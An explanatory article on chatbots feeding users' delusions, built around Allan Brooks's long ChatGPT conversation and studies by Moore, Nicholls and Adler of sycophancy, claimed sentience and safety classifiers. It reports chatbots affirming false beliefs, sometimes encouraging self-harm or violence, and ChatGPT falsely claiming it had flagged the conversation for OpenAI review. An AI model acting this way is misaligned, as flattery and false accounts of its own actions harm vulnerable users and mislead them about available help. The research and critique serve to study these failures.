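One transcript isn't enough to tell which of its features are typical. After reading parts of Brooks's transcript for the Times, Moore led the study that quotes the psychiatric manual. He and his colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. The logs showed delusional thinking, and each person or their relatives had reported psychological harm. The researchers drew up 28 labels, such as one for a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used a Gemini model to label every message.

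Nine of the 19 users had developed pseudoscientific theories, as Brooks did, and two felt they needed to report their discoveries to authorities. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. The paper reports sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures overstate flattery because they include any message that restates what the user has just said, which 36.3% of chatbot messages did.

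The automatic labeling also produces too many matches. On 280 randomly chosen messages, the Gemini model found 49 matches, while human raters found only 25 by majority vote. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to check.

Two of the researchers checked every message labelled as suicidal or violent. After the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm 56.4% of the time and encouraged or facilitated it 9.9% of the time. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases according to the paper's chart, but in 17% according to its text.

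Conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and become romantic. In Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore says that excessive enthusiasm can destabilise a user who is "primed for delusion". The study can't test this because it has no logs from unharmed users for comparison. It also isn't fully independent of the press reports, because some participants had already appeared in them and Brooks helped find participants.

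### A simulated user with delusions

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London ran a more controlled version of the Times's test in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026). They gave five models the same prompts with and without an earlier conversation. To create that conversation, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. In September 2025, the researcher talked to GPT-5 as Lee for 116 turns in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. GPT-5 adopted a persona called Anima and claimed to be conscious. So it could still join in a delusional spiral a month after its release, even though it pushed back more than GPT-4o.

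The researchers gave each model twelve prompts, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication, three times: with no conversation history, after the first 50 turns and after all 116. They gave four more prompts only after the full history, for a total of 200 replies. Human raters scored 195 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. They rated each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, including accepting the delusional premise, and on four protective ones, including suggesting outside help.

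| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose, safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Risk fell, safety rose |

GPT-4o behaved as Toner's account predicts. Its risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all 116 turns. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the history grew. With no history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's claims as metaphor or philosophy. With 50 turns of history, it refused to help him design experiments on reality and warned that his interpretations were becoming fixed. So a long delusional conversation can also give a model better evidence that something is wrong.

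The raters scored praise separately from acceptance of the premise. All five models scored low on praise, and several of the most harmful replies contained none. A chatbot that never called Brooks insightful but kept treating Chronoarithmics as real might have harmed him about as much.

The gap between the two groups of models is large, but the evidence comes from a single scenario. Nicholls and colleagues collected one reply to most prompts, and a single rater scored 135 of the 195 replies. They ran the models through an API in December 2025 and used the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which predates the flattering updates. The later turns were more extreme than the earlier ones, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of its content.

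*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for including only five models, for using a script that adapted to the chatbot's replies, and for leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The first objection is fair. The adaptive script matters less, because it adapted only while the researcher was creating the history, and all five models then received identical text. The objection about delusions is hard to accept, since Lee's history includes a supposedly conscious chatbot and he declares his love for it in one prompt.

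Nicholls told 404 Media (*Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*) that the progress at Anthropic and OpenAI makes it reasonable to hold AI companies to better safety practices. His results show that a model can resist this scenario after 116 turns, but not that it would resist a different delusion or a much longer conversation.

### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) repeated the Times's method on a much larger scale. They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 users and had newer models answer each user message in turn. Another model then scored the answers for 16 behaviours.

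Delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, appeared at a rate of 86.2% in the original replies and 15.6% in those of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026. The first rate is high partly because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50.3%. Comparing GPT-5.4 with that rerun is fairer and still shows a large improvement. Other companies' models did worse, with rates of 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20.

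Adding earlier messages made the answers worse. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also produced more delusional content as the history grew, whereas GPT-5.2 had improved with Lee's history. The two results may be compatible, because GPT-5.2 gained most of its safety in the first 50 turns, and *DelusionEval* added messages to excerpts that already contained some history. A model may need some context to recognise a delusion and then become less reliable over hundreds of further messages. Neither study used a history nearly as long as Brooks's.

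## What did Steven Adler find, and could OpenAI have noticed?

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and left late in 2024. His work covered product safety, tests for dangerous capabilities, ways for people to prove online that they are human, and preparation for much more powerful AI, according to *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In the spring of 2021, while he led product safety, he discovered that a customer's role-playing game was using OpenAI's models to produce sexual stories, some of them involving children. He writes in a New York Times opinion article, reprinted in edited form as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, that one analysis found more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses. The company had therefore found a problem in users' conversations and acted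 on it four years before Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi.

### The test after the rollback

On 8 May 2025, ten days after OpenAI began restoring the March version of GPT-4o, Adler published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* His team at OpenAI had built tests of whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code or persuade them to vote a certain way, and he wondered why the company hadn't caught the flattery. He thought the lack of a sycophancy test was only part of the answer, so he ran his own tests to find out what one would have shown and whether the restored version would pass. He called the results "extremely weird" in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, and concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave".

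In a common kind of sycophancy test, a researcher asks a model the same question several times and changes only the opinion the user expresses. For example, the user might love a business plan in one version and hate it in another. A sycophantic model changes its verdict on the plan to match the user. The test can also reveal a model that has learned to contradict people whatever they say. This is a risk after a hurried fix for sycophancy, since training a model to agree less doesn't automatically make it more accurate.

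Adler says a company can test for sycophancy with less than $10 worth of computing power, so cost can't explain why OpenAI had no such test before the April update. But a test of single questions would have revealed little about a conversation like Brooks's, in which each reply built on hundreds of earlier ones. To find out what happens in a three-week conversation, a company has to run much longer tests or look at real conversations.

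### ChatGPT's false report

Adler read about Brooks in the Times, contacted him and obtained the full transcript, which is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. He published his analysis on 2 October 2025. According to the TechCrunch article *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025), Adler was most concerned about the end of the conversation, after Brooks had realised that his discovery was worthless.

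Brooks told ChatGPT to report what had happened to OpenAI. It replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked for proof, it claimed that phrases such as "report yourself" triggered a "critical internal system-level moderation flag", and that OpenAI's safety teams would then review the session by hand (quoted in Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*). ChatGPT later told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was now a "high-severity incident".

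ChatGPT can't send a conversation to OpenAI's staff or see whether an automatic system has flagged one. Adler knew this from his time at the company, but ChatGPT's replies were so insistent that he began to wonder whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he asked the company, which confirmed that it had not. Brooks could hardly have been expected to know this when a former safety researcher had to check.

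The false report resembles the faked mathematics. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a proof and later for an escalation to OpenAI, and when it couldn't deliver either, it wrote as if it had. It was still doing this after his delusion had ended. The false report was also dangerous in a different way, because a user who believes that OpenAI's staff are already reviewing his case has less reason to contact them himself or look for help elsewhere.

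### The replies from support

Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team repeatedly, said that ChatGPT had "a severe psychological impact" on him, and included excerpts from the conversation. He got several automated messages before he reached a person. The replies were largely generic, according to Nolan, and some gave advice on personalisation settings, including how to change the name ChatGPT called him by. Support staff did not pass the case to the Trust & Safety team, which deals with harm to users.

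Brooks's reports to OpenAI are the clearest evidence Adler found that the company could have noticed the problem. Brooks described it in plain words and supplied examples, so the evidence doesn't depend on a classifier or on anyone's interpretation of the transcript. The reports came too late to help him out of his spiral, but they could have alerted OpenAI to other people in the same situation. Adler told Nolan that people accept that AI makes mistakes but still hope there are humans watching who will catch the worst cases. The correspondence shows that a detailed complaint could go through several rounds of replies without reaching the people responsible for acting on it, though one case can't show how often this happened.

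### How the classifiers work

Adler also asked whether OpenAI could have noticed the problem before Brooks complained. In March 2025, two months before the conversation began, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released a set of classifiers for studying the emotional side of ChatGPT use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) explains how they work. Each classifier is a written question that a language model answers about part of a conversation. One question is whether the chatbot's message uses a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie". The model receives some earlier messages for context, with the message to be judged marked, and answers yes, no or unsure.

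The first version has 25 classifiers in two tiers. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If one of these is positive, the system runs the narrower classifiers linked to it. Twelve of the narrower classifiers apply to the user's messages, six to the chatbot's, and two to an exchange between them. Most conversations have little emotional content, so the system can skip the second tier for them, which saves a great deal of computing.

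Adler applied some of the classifiers to parts of the transcript. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, in this case as a genius who could save the world. Neither label is in the first version of the classifiers, so both presumably come from the expanded second set that Phang and colleagues also made public.

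According to Landymore, Adler wrote that anyone at OpenAI who used the company's own tools would have seen "the concerning signs". The tools were practical to use on a large scale, since Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone having to read them. But OpenAI had called the project a first step and had not committed to using the classifiers in its product. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the over-validation but that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". No public evidence shows whether OpenAI failed to run them on Brooks's conversation or ran them and didn't act on the results.

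### What 85% can tell us

Both percentages come from one transcript, which Adler chose because it had gone badly. His 200 messages are also a small part of a conversation with more than 5,000 exchanges. If he drew them at random, the 85% is probably within about five percentage points of the figure for the whole conversation. If he drew them from the most extreme days, the figure for the whole conversation could be much lower.

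The labels are also automatic. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of examples and expect some mistakes. They treat the results as descriptive statistics about groups of users and warn against reading them as a precise account of any single conversation. Similar automatic labelling produced too many matches in Moore's study of chat logs.

A more serious gap is that Adler's result has no comparison with ordinary chats. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter may also get a long run of agreeable replies. If ChatGPT showed unwavering agreement in 80% of its messages to everyone, Brooks's 85% would be almost normal, though the overall rate would be alarming. If the usual figure were 10%, his conversation would stand out within a day. Phang and colleagues found that their classifiers fire at very different rates in normal use, so one can't guess the usual figure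 from a label's name.

Without it, OpenAI couldn't have known what threshold to set for an alarm. Suppose that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, are in trouble. That percentage is OpenAI's later estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an alarm catches all of them but also flags 1% of everyone else, it produces about 8 million false alarms a week, and only one flagged user in 15 needs help. If it flags only 0.1% of everyone else, about two in five flagged users need help, but there are still 800,000 false alarms a week.

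Conversation length makes this harder. Phang and colleagues count a conversation as positive if any message in it is, which they note favours false positives in long conversations. With a false-positive rate of 1% for each message, a chat with 100 independent messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false positive, and one as long as Brooks's would almost certainly have many. Adler avoided this by reporting the share of messages flagged. An alarm could also use that share, and go off only when it stays high for days or coincides with something else unusual, such as 14 hours of use a day.

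How accurate the alarm needs to be also depends on what OpenAI does when it goes off. Suggesting a break uses only a few seconds of a contented user's time, so OpenAI could do so to millions of people by mistake without much harm. Having staff read private conversations is far more intrusive and needs much better evidence. The classifiers of March 2025 were probably accurate enough for suggesting breaks, but nobody has shown that they were accurate enough to justify staff review.

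### Adler's recommendations and OpenAI's reply

Adler thinks OpenAI should use its classifiers, give support teams enough staff, and make sure that ChatGPT answers honestly about what it can do. The last may be the easiest to carry out. OpenAI could ask ChatGPT in hundreds of different ways to report a conversation and count how often it falsely claims to have done so.

He also recommends conceptual search, which looks for an idea instead of particular words. Typically, a program converts each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists, then finds those closest to a known example. A keyword search for "Chronoarithmics" would find only Brooks, but a conceptual search based on the excerpts Brooks sent to support might have found other conversations in which ChatGPT was telling people they had broken the world's encryption. The drawback is that OpenAI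 would have to scan everyone's conversations, including those of people who had done nothing unusual.

Adler also suggests that chatbots encourage people to start new chats more often. According to Zeff, OpenAI says it already does this and that its safeguards work less well in longer conversations. But cross-chat memory might have carried Brooks's theory into a new chat, so the nudge would work better if the new chat didn't use that memory.

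An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the interactions "were with an earlier version of ChatGPT". The spokesperson said that in the months since, the company had worked with mental health experts to improve its responses to people in distress, by directing them to professional help, strengthening safeguards and encouraging breaks during long sessions. The tests with the simulated user Lee support part of this for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5 had joined in Lee's delusion only weeks before the spokesperson's reply.

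The reply also leaves out two of Adler's main complaints. A newer model doesn't explain why support staff failed to escalate a clear report, or show whether OpenAI now runs its classifiers on live conversations. Zeff notes that GPT-5 has a router that sends sensitive messages to safer models. The router needs some automatic way to recognise those messages, so OpenAI had probably adopted something like Adler's idea by then, though it hadn't said how well it worked. The company had described a plan to rebuild support around AI, while Adler was asking for more capable people.

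Adler told Nolan that delusions were too common and too similar to be a glitch, and that the number of future cases depends on what the companies do. He doesn't think the problem is inherent in the technology.

### Relying on OpenAI's own figures

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and would soon allow erotica for verified adults. Adler had helped prohibit erotica in 2021. In his Times article, quoted in Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*, he responded that he had "major questions" about whether the problems were fixed.

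The day before the article appeared, OpenAI published estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users, according to the Times extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. OpenAI also said it had made responses that fell short of its desired behaviour 65% to 80% less common.

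The figure of 560,000 people a week doesn't measure how many people are in delusional spirals. It includes people who were already ill and would have written the same things to anyone, and it leaves out anyone whose grandiose theory didn't look like a symptom. Because the rate is so low, small errors would also change the estimate a lot. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 0.05% of ordinary users, about 70% of the people it counted would have been flagged by mistake. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that NPR could not verify the estimate.

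Adler called the release a small step. He objected that it had no earlier figures for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether anything had improved. The claimed reduction of 65% to 80% doesn't settle this, because it measures ChatGPT's responses against a standard OpenAI set, and Adler wanted to know whether fewer users were in trouble. OpenAI wasn't searching for psychosis in the spring of 2025, but it could apply its new method to conversations it still has from that time, much as Adler applied the classifiers to Brooks's. Even an imperfect method can reveal a trend if it makes roughly the same errors in both periods.

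Adler worried more generally about companies reporting on themselves. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes his newsletter, where he wrote that they "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". This doesn't make the published figures false, and half a million users with possible signs of psychosis or mania does not reflect well on OpenAI. But a company that chooses when to publish can wait for a month with better figures. Adler proposed regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit already produce for other kinds of harm. OpenAI did not commit to a schedule, and it warned that future measurements might not be directly comparable with the ones it had published.

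Adler appears to have kept this view. Reletter's directory page for his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, lists a later post titled "Don't let OpenAI grade its own homework". Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, in one of a group of cases that the company called "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". Outsiders may eventually learn more through his lawsuit, because his lawyers could ask for OpenAI's internal records of his complaints and of any automatic flags on his conversation.
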